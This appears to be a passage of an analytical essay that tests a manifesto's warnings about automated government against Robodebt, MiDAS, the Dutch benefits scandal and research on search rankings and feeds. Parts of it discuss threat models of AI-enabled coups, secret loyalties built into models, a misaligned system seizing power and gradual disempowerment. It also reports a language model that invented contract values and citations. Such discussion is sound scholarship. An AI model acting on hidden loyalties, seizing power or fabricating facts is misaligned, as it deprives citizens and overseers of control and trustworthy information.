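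Uniformity does make errors easier to fix, though, because correcting one rule corrects every future case, while retraining 100 officers is slow and uncertain. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, includes testimony from the computer scientist Anton van den Hengel that bias in machines is easier to expose and correct than bias in people. Robodebt's errors were easier to expose and correct once anyone with authority wanted to know about them. The department could have compared a few hundred income averages with real payslips in an afternoon. Its own pilot had already implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce probably inaccurate debts, according to the extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

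Errors turned into debts because all three systems made citizens prove their innocence. This costs an agency little, since silence counts as an admission, but it does the most harm to people who are ill, have moved or cannot use the website. It also hides the error rate, because the accounts don't distinguish a wrongly accused person who gives up and pays from a guilty one.

Staff might have caught the mistakes, but the systems were built to save their time. A Centrelink worker told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check Robodebt's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. MiDAS had no active human oversight for almost two years. Dutch officials reviewed the flagged applications, but a reviewer who doesn't know why an application was flagged can easily assume there was a good reason.

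Appeals came too late or changed too little. The notices did not explain how a Robodebt was calculated, which made it hard to challenge. Some people won at a tribunal, which ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other people could not easily learn of them. The last individual compensation payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

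### Newer systems

Australia has since automated another decision about vulnerable people. In November 2025 its health department made the Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory for aged care. Human assessors collect information about an older person, and the tool then determines the level of funding. By April 2026 the Ombudsman was investigating complaints about it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) objected that when somebody asks for a review, the system decides again and no human makes the final decision. The fault here is that officers cannot change the result, whereas under Robodebt they could not check the evidence. Like Robodebt, though, the tool appears to use fixed rules rather than newer AI.

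In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that an engineer at the US Department of Government Efficiency had built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The engineer asked a large language model to judge whether each contract was essential, but gave it only about the first 10,000 characters of each one. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as dispensable. It also invented contract values, listing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth only thousands.

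Here, too, one design choice damaged many judgements, but the harm was far smaller than Robodebt's, even though the technology was far more advanced. The veterans' department said its staff reviewed the list, and ProPublica could identify only about two dozen cancellations among the flagged contracts. The tool also judged contracts rather than people, so nobody received a demand for money. However, its errors would be harder to prove in court, because a claimant can show that averaging is wrong with simple arithmetic, while a language model can produce a different, equally fluent explanation each time someone asks.

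Better models should make fewer mistakes of this sort, and by late 2026 they are much better. A current model that had the student's payslips would probably notice that she had stopped work in December. But officers had already been working this out for years, and Robodebt failed because the government chose a cheaper method.

### What "sooner or later" means

People know about the three cases because the systems failed, so the cases show that extensive damage can happen but not that it must. Nobody has counted the automated benefit systems that have worked tolerably well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

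Suppose, for illustration, that a serious failure has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. Over 100 years it is about 87%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. A country with 20 separate systems, each with the same risk, would have a 33% chance of at least one failure in any single year.

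This calculation assumes that the risk is constant and that each year is independent of the others. Neither is likely. If governments copy a method or buy from the same supplier, their failures will cluster. The size of the risk may also be uncertain. If it is equally likely to be zero or 4% a year, the average is still 2%, but the chance of at least one failure in 50 years falls to about 44%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero.

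Learning matters more. If the yearly risk starts at 2% and safeguards reduce it by a tenth every year, the chance of a failure in 50 years is only about 18%, and it hardly rises after that, even over an infinite future. If the risks are independent, failure is certain sooner or later only when the yearly risks add up to infinity, as they do if the risk stays constant, however small it is.

Premise 2 can still hold in one respect despite this objection. A country that learns only from its own disasters must have one first, so its learning can reduce only the chance of another. With a constant annual risk of 2%, the chance of two or more disasters in 50 years is about 26%. If the first disaster makes the country careful enough to cut the annual risk to 0.5%, the chance of two or more falls to about 8%.

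Australia has learned some lessons from Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has adopted the Royal Commission's recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Tse (2026), in *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*, reports that in November 2026 the Treasurer confirmed a pause in tax office letters about unpaid pension contributions after critics compared them to Robodebt. The government reacted much more quickly than it did to Robodebt itself, whose problems it denied for four years.

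The Royal Commission recommended considering a common legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules, a clear route to review, and a body to audit the decisions. Kate Chaney, an MP outside the government, complains in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that no such framework exists. Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* reports that the government is unlikely to support her bill because it is preparing its own. UTS (2026) warned in June that a government bill on disability support would let computers make even discretionary decisions. In October, the government invited more than 50,000 people to seek compensation for unlawful suspensions of their benefits, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

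Some European governments have kept using the methods behind the Dutch scandal. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* lists Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia among the countries that still used AI to look for benefit fraud four years later. In the Netherlands, a commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in May 2026, according to NL Times (2026). The risk may well be falling, but not steadily enough to make another failure unlikely.

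### Who stopped the damage

All three countries remained democracies. Australian recipients sued the government, and in Deanna Amato's case the court declared that averages alone could not establish a debt. Voters later elected a new government, which set up the Royal Commission. Dutch journalists and members of parliament pursued the tax authority until the cabinet fell. In Michigan, auditors, reporters and claimants' lawyers exposed MiDAS. The main objection to using such cases to support the manifesto's larger warning is that institutions outside the agencies were able to stop the damage.

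The Royal Commission found that Australia's Ombudsman, its privacy regulator and the tribunal had presented no real hindrance to Robodebt. Officials gave the Ombudsman a false account in 2017, and ministers then cited his favourable report as proof that the scheme was lawful. A minister's use of benefit recipients' information in the media discouraged criticism. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in court in 2019, the department recalculated it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Ordinary officials in a working democracy neutralised one check after another for years, until a second court case against the scheme succeeded.

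Getting from premise 2 to premise 3 therefore requires showing that a government could disable all the means of correction together, including the courts, the press and elections, and that automation would make this easier. More cases of wrongful debts would not show this. A government that ignored a final court ruling against its automated system, and could keep the system running without officials who might refuse, would be much better evidence.

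People can also become worse at correcting automated systems without anyone attacking their ability to do so, if those responsible for the checks hand them over to AI. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a review of Australia's automated system for penalising jobseekers. It had used a language model in preparing the report, which cited nonexistent papers and contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Amato's case. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors because he knew the literature.

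## What totalitarian rule is and what automation would change

Premise 3 is that technologies in conflict with core values could lead to an automated society "with totalitarian features". Opponents of Mussolini invented the word "totalitarian" to describe his regime, and the Fascists then adopted it, as the political scientist Juan Linz recounts in *Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*. By the 1950s scholars were using it for Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, and disagreed about what set those regimes apart from ordinary dictatorships.

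### Party, terror and the whole of life

In 1956 Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski answered with a checklist. Brooker, in *Non-Democratic Regimes*, gives their six features, which they thought supported one another:

- an ideology
- a single party, typically led by one person
- a police force that uses terror
- a monopoly of communications
- a monopoly of weapons
- a centrally directed economy

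Four of these have a technological side, presumably all but the ideology and the party. Friedrich and Brzezinski did not think control was ever complete. They described "islands of separateness", such as churches and universities, where people could hold back from the regime. They also expected police terror to decline once a new generation conformed out of habit. Their 1965 edition, which *The Totalitarian Syndrome* reproduces in part, allows for terror that is "physical or psychic".

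Bäcker and Rak (2021) object that Friedrich and Brzezinski never drew a line between having a feature on their checklist and not having it. Most modern states come close to a monopoly of heavy weapons, and democracies at war have directed their economies and censored the news. If one or two totalitarian features were enough to confirm the manifesto, Britain in 1941 would count as confirmation. Premise 3 is therefore worth testing only if it means that enough features appear together to change the kind of regime people live under.

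Hannah Arendt used a much stricter definition in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She counted as totalitarian only Nazi Germany from 1938, the Soviet Union from 1929, and the regimes the Soviets installed in Eastern Europe after the war. She thought such regimes sought to dominate every person "in each and every sphere of life" through terror. The secret police first targeted real opponents, then people whom the ideology defined as enemies, such as Jews or members of a supposed class, and finally people chosen at random. In the camps, the regime tried to destroy human spontaneity. Arendt thought that totalitarian movements formed from isolated people without normal social ties, and that Stalin created such people through his purges. According to Brooker, historians have never much liked this account of totalitarianism's origins.

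Linz was studying Franco's Spain, which was plainly a dictatorship but did not fit either description, so he called it authoritarian. Linz and Stepan's *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* compares the two kinds of regime on four dimensions. A totalitarian regime eliminates almost all independent organisations, follows a utopian ideology, drafts people into mass organisations and has a leader whose power has no defined limits. An authoritarian regime lets some independent groups survive, has no elaborate ideology, mostly does not mobilise people and exercises power within vague but fairly predictable limits. Terror is not one of the four dimensions, and Linz concluded from Cuba and East Germany that a totalitarian regime could manage without terror on Stalin's scale. He called Fascist Italy a case of "arrested totalitarianism" because the king, the army and the church limited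 Mussolini's power.

Totalitarian rule is rare even among dictatorships. Linz and Stepan took a survey of 167 countries and excluded 42 long-standing democracies. Of the other 125, only nine had the worst possible score for political rights and civil liberties in every year from 1978 to 1987. This count is crude because the survey didn't measure ideology or mobilisation, but it suggests that evidence of AI helping dictators is mostly about authoritarian rather than totalitarian rule.

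Linz's version suits premise 3 best because it doesn't exclude an automated society merely for having no camps. Totalitarian rule tries to direct the whole of life, including belief, and tolerates no independent institutions. Authoritarian rule has little accountability and limited pluralism but leaves much of private life alone. A totalitarian attempt to control belief can fail. According to a study that Brooker cites, Nazi leaders in one German town could make people attend meetings and feign enthusiasm, but this was "largely a mutually agreed charade".

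### Control without a party or open terror

An automated society could have several of the six features without looking like a 1930s dictatorship. Whoever ran the main recommender systems and chatbots could control most of what people read without owning a newspaper. A scoring system that determined who got loans and jobs would steer much of the economy without a planning ministry. If software also watched everyone and could cut off their access to trains or bank accounts, people might censor themselves from fear, which is perhaps what "psychic" terror means.

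The party and the ideology are harder to replace. The party had members in every workplace who watched their colleagues and organised their enthusiasm. Software can do the watching, but it would probably not produce the enthusiasm. A target that the systems maximise, such as national output or average lifespan, would replace the ideology. The manifesto calls this a "one-dimensional goal function". It could govern daily conduct in as much detail as an ideology, yet nobody would have to believe in it. A government that needed only compliance could let its citizens be politically passive, which no totalitarian party would have accepted.

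The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville came closer to this picture in 1840, in the second volume of *Democracy in America*. He imagined a vast protective power above a crowd of equal citizens, each absorbed in small pleasures. It would provide for their needs, manage their affairs and cover society with a web of petty rules. It would soften and guide people's wills but seldom break them. Tocqueville admitted that the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit. He thought this mild form of control could exist alongside elections, with citizens leaving their dependence just long enough to choose their master.

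That description is loose, however. The economist Friedrich Hayek later quoted it against the British welfare state, where voters regularly removed governments. John Danaher's term "algocracy" is more precise. He took it from the sociologist A. Aneesh and used it in a 2016 article for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He worried mainly about legitimacy, because people should be able to take part in public decisions and understand the reasons for them, and opaque algorithms can make both impossible even when they make better decisions. An algocracy may have no dictator and may not be totalitarian, because a state could let algorithms allocate every hospital bed while leaving churches, newspapers and opposition parties alone.

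### Is liberal paternalism a totalitarian regime?

The manifesto's boldest claim is that "liberal paternalism" is a totalitarian regime "with a rosy cover". It draws this conclusion directly from a sentence about a superintelligent system of central control, which it calls a new form of dictatorship. It is probably right about that system, but most of what governments do under the name of paternalism is nothing like it.

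Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who call their view libertarian paternalism, usually reply to such charges that a nudge has to be easy and cheap to avoid. If a government enrols workers in a pension scheme automatically, anyone who would rather have the money now can fill in a form and leave. Thaler and Sunstein add that some steering is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put some dish first. They also think governments should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public. A country with automatic pensions still has its courts, press and opposition, so it is far from totalitarian on the definitions of Linz, Arendt, or Friedrich and Brzezinski.

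The reply that people can always opt out is much weaker against big nudging, which fits each nudge to the person. Suppose 20% of workers opt out of the pension scheme. A planner who could predict who they were might show each of them a different form, worded for that person's fears, until only 2% opted out. Everyone would still have the same options, but the planner would have decided nearly everyone's pension, and the 18% of workers who changed course would not know that their forms differed from their neighbours'. How well such tailoring works is an empirical question, but being free to opt out is a poor defence when the planner has designed each form to stop its recipient from doing so.

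The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would object even if the planner did none of this. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, in which a person is free when nobody has uncontrolled power over them. He gives the example of a kindly master's slave, who may go for years without an unwelcome order but lives as he likes only because the master lets him. Pettit makes the same point with Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges almost every wish but could lawfully stop at any moment. On this view, whether a nudge leaves choices open matters much less than whether the people it affects can find out about it, contest it and remove those responsible.

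Some liberal philosophers reply that a power nobody is likely to use takes little freedom away. They argue that if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, almost everyone would be unfree, because a few strong neighbours could always gang up on them. This argument is reasonable for neighbours but weaker for a planner who holds everyone's data, because the planner could act right away without having to organise anybody.

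Pettit's answer also shows why the manifesto's phrase is wrong. Domination is far more common than totalitarian rule. An employer who can dismiss people on a whim dominates them, but only at work. The manifesto cites Kant's view that a state which tries to determine its citizens' happiness is a despot. This supports a charge of despotism, which is much older and broader than totalitarianism. The manifesto would have been right to say that good intentions do not justify a power citizens cannot check.

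### A wise king, a watched democracy and a single platform

The manifesto also describes a "wise king" who uses data to produce good economic and social outcomes without involving citizens in democratic decisions. A benevolent king whose methods work, and who leaves churches, universities and newspapers independent, would be authoritarian rather than totalitarian by Linz's standard. His rule would closely resemble the mild despotism Tocqueville described. Pettit would say that his subjects are dominated, however well they live.

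The wise king could slide into totalitarian rule by trying to do good. Suppose he tries to maximise happiness, which he measures with surveys, and some subjects are unhappy because they want to govern themselves. He can give up some of his power or persuade them to want something else. With good enough tools of persuasion, persuading them is easier for him, and it raises the survey score. He would then be choosing the wishes he had set out to serve. He would also have a reason to weaken any church or newspaper that encouraged the old ones. A truly wise king might see that he needs information from his critics, but his subjects would have no way to make him listen.

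A state that records every conversation is not totalitarian if parties compete in free elections and courts work normally, because few of the six features are present and voters can dismiss the government. But those elections would be hard to keep free. Ministers who can search the recordings can learn the opposition's plans and every journalist's sources. The arrangement is stable only if somebody outside the government controls access and refuses ministers who ask. That job would be one of the most important in the country, and a future government would be tempted to appoint an ally to it.

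Suppose one company runs the only platform for news, messages, payments and job advertisements. Scientific American's version of the manifesto says, in a box on citizen scores, that in a democracy it would be "ultimately irrelevant" whether the state or influential companies set the rules. That is nearly true for someone the platform has banned. But a company can't put anyone in prison, and it usually wants people's money and attention more than their belief. Citizens can also vote for a government that breaks the company up, whereas people under a dictator have no higher authority to appeal to. That difference shrinks if politicians need the platform to reach voters and the state needs it to pay pensions.

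### The people a ruler needs

In all these cases, much depends on who would have to cooperate. The philosopher David Hume wrote in the 18th century that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his Mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, like men, through their opinions. Later rulers have had the same problem. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write that states have needed taxes, soldiers, officials and much voluntary compliance from their populations. They argue that this need, perhaps more than elections, has made governments serve their people.

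Surveillance used to need people too. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) reports that towards the end of East Germany, its secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants in a population of about 16 million. Together they made up about one person in 60. Page points out that AI could assign an agent to watch every citizen at a fraction of the cost. A human agent might also talk to family or defect to the West, which an AI agent cannot do.

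Ordinary officials also matter because somebody has to carry out laws and orders. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) notes that presidential orders often have no real effect until they change what civil servants do. An official who thinks an order is illegal can ask for it in writing, lose the file, tell a journalist or resign. A government can use automation to end such resistance, either by replacing officials with software or by watching them more closely.

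Surveillance takes far less capable technology. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), Nagawa, a scholar at Stanford, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot see exactly what they think or do, but that AI is making this easier to see. States are collecting more data on their own staff, and AI tools can merge and analyse records that used to sit in separate systems, so illiberal leaders can identify and punish supposedly disloyal officials at scale. To trace the leak of a memo that 40 people had opened, an investigator once had to interview them all. Software that combines the document log with records from door passes, work phones and travel claims might narrow the list to two within hours. Nagawa wants the laws that protect officials' independence updated to address such surveillance.

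Her argument about the means is persuasive, but official resistance does not always serve democracy. Civil servants can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, and in the Robodebt affair officials used their privacy to mislead the Ombudsman. People can also use the same tools to monitor the powerful. Page describes how Brazilian activists built software called Rosie in 2016, which looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. The effect of such tools depends on who can see the records. A court or an auditor with access to officials' messages might have ended Robodebt years earlier, but a minister with the same access might have found the people likely to talk.

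Dependence on people did not prevent the worst regimes of the last century, since Hitler and Stalin found all the officials and guards they needed. Refusal has mattered most in crises. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that human control of nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid a world war, and asks whether military AI could permit the same kind of disobedience.

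Automation could, in principle, make illegal orders either easier or harder to carry out. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one refuses. If one AI model does all 20 jobs and has the same 5% chance of refusing, the order goes through 95% of the time, because every copy makes the same decision. But if its developers had trained the model to refuse such orders, and the training worked, every copy would refuse, and the ruler would have to retrain the model or get another one. Real officials influence one another, so the 64% is only a rough figure, but automation would still replace many small decisions to obey with a few large ones made when the system is built.

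### A ruler or a small group

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that coups have always needed many helpers, and that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need. They described three dangers. A head of state could have AI systems made loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Somebody inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that armies and ministries then use. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted developers to make models refuse to assist a coup, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several parties.

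*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that outsiders might also take over a military AI through hacking or political subversion. It says that, at the extreme, nearly all global power could end up with one country, one company or even one person.

However, machines are not guaranteed to obey. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that no interrogator can frighten a machine into confessing, that "machine loyalty" is no loyalty at all, and that automation will leave the regime with a growing number of redundant and angry citizens. The claim about interrogation is somewhat beside the point, since a ruler whose AI worked as intended would have nothing to extract from it. The claim about loyalty is stronger, because developers still cannot be sure what a trained model will do in a new situation.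 But citizens would not necessarily regain their freedom if the ruler's plan failed. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* (the Davidson report) argued that anyone who seizes power with AI must trust it and can't easily use people to keep it in check, which makes it easier for a misaligned system to seize power for itself.

A different objection is that systems for predicting disloyalty make errors. Such a system flags anyone whose risk score is above a chosen threshold. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that a low threshold flags innocent people, whose punishment causes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats, and that China's rulers have swung between the two. These errors constrain a regime that needs its people. The constraint weakens as automation advances, because a ruler with automated factories and police loses less by arresting an innocent engineer and has less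 to fear from her colleagues.

Armies in late 2026 still consist mostly of people, so a coup without soldiers is not yet possible. Office work is much closer to being automated. A leader already in office could, without a coup, replace officials with AI or intimidate them one ministry at a time, and this would look at first like a cost-saving programme.

### A company

A company could gain control by turning a temporary lead in AI into permanent economic dominance, one of the mechanisms *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists. It could also gain control by becoming more useful than the state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) build on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor, where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. They warn that advanced AI could push countries out of the corridor on either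 side, towards a "despotic Leviathan" that surveils and controls everybody or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its legitimacy to private actors with better AI. People who get their schooling, medical advice and legal protection from one firm's AI might come to see the government as expensive and irrelevant.

The company would still be vulnerable to the state, because it needs electricity, chips and buildings, and the police of whatever country these are in can enter the sites. It also has rivals, and its employees can resign or leak information. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. One must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

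That explanation is weak for a company acting alone, but more convincing if the company and the state need each other. A government that runs its welfare offices and its army on one supplier's models will hesitate to prosecute that supplier, which will also be reluctant to refuse the government. Sania and colleagues found that systems split among many parties can enable authoritarian practices, as centralized ones can, because each party can blame another when something goes wrong.

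### AI systems, one decision at a time

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control without a coup or an AI plotting to take power, because AI becomes the cheaper and better choice for one job after another. A state that kept human administrators would fall behind states that replaced them with AI, and a minister who ignored the AI's advice would make worse decisions than a colleague who followed it. Each step would be reasonable, but eventually elected politicians would be approving laws that AI systems had drafted and that only other AI systems could explain.

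The paper argues that little would then keep the state on its citizens' side. If most tax revenue comes from AI companies, the government has less reason to educate people or listen to them. The paper compares this to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. It distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich and safe but no longer influence what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. It describes the end point of absolute disempowerment as "a novel form of totalitarian system".

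Norway doesn't fit this comparison well. It became one of the world's major oil exporters and stayed democratic. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, put much of the revenue into a public fund and kept taxing its citizens. So a state that could ignore its people won't necessarily do so if they already had firm control over it. The outcome of automation is therefore less certain than the rentier comparison suggests, and it depends partly on whether people have that control before automation arrives.

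In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a broader objection, arguing that gradual scenarios treat technology as the driving force and society as passive. Kulveit and his co-authors describe feedback that strengthens the trend, such as companies using their growing wealth to lobby for more automation, but hardly any that weakens it. Historically, people have interpreted events, organised, gone on strike and voted, and Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI well before any gradual disempowerment is complete. *Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates part of this objection. It argues that people who try to protect their jobs through politics will find companies influencing politics too, and that AI could make it harder for citizens to coordinate.

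Jedlička seems right that the slide would meet open resistance. Whether that resistance succeeds probably depends on when it comes, since a strike is effective only while the strikers' work is needed. His objection is therefore stronger for the early stages than for the later ones.

Even if Kulveit and his colleagues are right about the whole process, the result would fit premise 3 better than premise 4. Thousands of AI systems working for competing ministries and companies could leave people with no say over their lives, but they would not be one centralised AI, and there would be no ruler with a plan for what everyone should believe. Linz's categories are for states that somebody rules, so a state that nobody controlled any longer would be hard to place in any of them.

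## Control over what people know

The first part of premise 4 is that one centralised AI would control what people know. There are at least five points between an event and the person who hears about it where somebody can intervene. A censor can stop a website from publishing a report. A search engine can list the report on its fifth page, where few people look. A recommender system can leave it out of people's feeds, and they won't notice because they never asked for it. A chatbot can omit it from an answer, refuse to discuss it or get it wrong. Whoever selects a model's training text, or puts large amounts of their own text online, can influence the model's answers before anyone asks a question.

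Some of these interventions are much easier to notice than others. Writers can see when their article has been deleted, but if it is demoted, they can still open it and may never learn that hardly anyone else sees it. When a chatbot omits a fact, its answer has no visible gap, so readers can discover the omission only if they already know the fact or ask somewhere else.

### Search rankings

Gerd Gigerenzer's part of the manifesto, in Scientific American, describes an experiment on undecided voters during India's 2014 election. He adds an estimate that listing pages favourable to a candidate first raises that candidate's share of the undecided vote by 20 percentage points. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson ran the experiment and published it in 2015 with four other experiments. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in testimony to the US Senate.

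The two researchers built a mock search engine with 30 real results on five pages. Participants read about the candidates, stated how they would vote, searched for up to 15 minutes, then stated their choice again. Everyone in a given experiment had the same 30 results, and only the order differed. The results most favourable to one candidate came first for one group and last for another. The American experiments used Australia's 2010 election, so that participants would know almost nothing about the candidates, and included a control group whose results favoured neither.

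Epstein and Robertson reported the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the favoured candidate. If that number rises from 50 to 60 out of 100, the increase is 20%, but the candidate has gained only 10 percentage points. Their raw counts allow both calculations:

| Experiment | People shown biased rankings | Favoured candidate's share, before and after | Relative increase | Gain in points |
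|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 68 | 45.6% to 67.6% | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, second | 68 | 44.1% to 72.1% | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, third | 68 | 44.1% to 60.3% | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 50.1% to 68.6% | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, during the campaign | 2,150 | 33.9% to 37.4% | 10.6% | 3.6 |

So 20 points is about right for Americans choosing between two Australians they had barely heard of, but it is more than five times the effect on the Indian voters Gigerenzer was writing about. The Indian study does include a figure near 20, but it is a relative increase, which rose from 10.6% to 19.8% when Epstein and Robertson removed the 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They reasoned that a company would not send biased rankings to people likely to react against them. But the company would have to identify those people beforehand. Some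 voters also change their minds for unrelated reasons, so removing only those who moved away from the favoured candidate exaggerates the effect. Even with them removed, the gain is only 6.4 points.

The effect seems real. In the large online experiment, the control group drifted 6.3 points towards Julia Gillard. After subtracting this drift, the biased rankings moved people 18.3 points towards her in one group and 18.9 points towards Tony Abbott in the other, so the shifts were nearly equal. Hardly any of the Indian voters seemed to notice the bias, although the researchers only asked whether anything had bothered them and admit that this probably missed some people. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later study in the same series, suggests why people trust high-ranked results. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn to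 trust the top result and keep trusting it when the question has no single right answer.

How much the effect could change an election is much less clear. Participants searched once and voted again minutes later, and the researchers concede that the shift may be temporary. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* argues that repeated exposure to similar bias can produce larger shifts, but these may not last until polling day either. To estimate the winning margin that a search engine could overturn, Epstein and Robertson multiplied the share of voters online, the share of those who are undecided, and the relative increase. With 80%, 10% and 25%, the result is 2 percentage points. Replacing the 25% with the 10.6% they measured in India gives less than 1 point.

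In ProMarket, Epstein nevertheless wrote that Google has likely been deciding more than 25% of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper estimates that nearly 25% of national elections have margins under 3%, so his claim seems to count every close election as decided by Google. The experiments contain no evidence that Google favoured any candidate. The Benton Institute's *Research in India suggests Google search results can influence an election* calls Epstein "a vocal critic of Google", so it matters whether other people can reproduce his results.

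His own institute has done so on other topics. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tested 1,137 Americans without strong views on AI, fracking or the origins of homosexuality, and found relative increases of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) describes a separate test in which participants saw results in either the most or the least biased order. The bias predicted their change of opinion only when they clicked through to the articles. Rankings apparently change opinions mainly by determining what people read, so a person who reads further down the list has some protection.

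Fewer people will read further down the results if the search engine answers the question itself. In the first experiment of *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, adding an answer box to biased results made no significant difference to the shift in votes, but people clicked on 21% fewer results.

### Feeds and filter bubbles

The manifesto also warns that personalised information creates a "filter bubble", in which people mostly see opinions they already hold. Scientific American's version calls this "a kind of digital prison for our thinking". If that were right, switching off personalisation should expose people to more opinions that differ from their own.

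Meta let academics test this during the 2020 US election. Some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent far less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that three such experiments greatly changed what people saw but did not notably affect their political attitudes over three months. According to SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, leaving the platforms did not change attitudes or belief in claims of electoral fraud either. However, Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm during the chronological-feed experiment to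 limit false claims of voter fraud after the election, so the comparison is weaker evidence about its normal algorithm.

An experiment on X suggests another reason for the null results. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right on several questions. For example, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The views of people who switched the other way hardly changed. Users began following conservative activists the algorithm had shown them, and kept following them after it was turned off. Turning an algorithm off does not undo its earlier effects, so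 the 2020 experiments could have missed its influence.

The groups may also have differed from the start, because choosing the chronological feed takes some effort. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known characteristics, but acknowledge they can't rule out differences in personality.

Their data on the feeds themselves relate more directly to knowledge. News organisations supplied about 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from activists and entertainers rose. This is a large change in what people are likely to learn from X, and it did not require deleting any articles. But the data do not fit the idea of a bubble very well. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts Democrats saw in the algorithmic feed, against 5.4% in the chronological feed. Most of Democrats' isolation came from whom they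 had chosen to follow, and the algorithm slightly reduced it, although it also promoted activists from each user's own side.

Outsiders can rearrange X's feed too. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension that sent each political post to a language model. The model scored the post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved posts with at least four of these attitudes down some participants' feeds and added such posts to others'. On a 100-degree scale, feelings towards the other party became about 2 degrees warmer when the posts were moved down and about 2.5 degrees colder when they were added. Almost three quarters of the 1,256 participants said the extension did not affect their experience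 of X, which suggests that a platform's owner could make such changes without many complaints.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Over six months, their five alternative rankings together reduced hostility between the parties by only 0.03 standard deviations. They had no measurable effect on people's knowledge of the news, even though one ranking added posts from 95 credible news sources. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see the ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because people who write posts would adapt too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) supports the general point by finding that a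 chronological feed makes the whole debate less segregated, an effect that experiments on individuals do not detect.

On balance, feeds change what people see a great deal and what they believe somewhat. "Prison" is too strong a word, because people can and do get news elsewhere.

### What chatbots refuse to discuss

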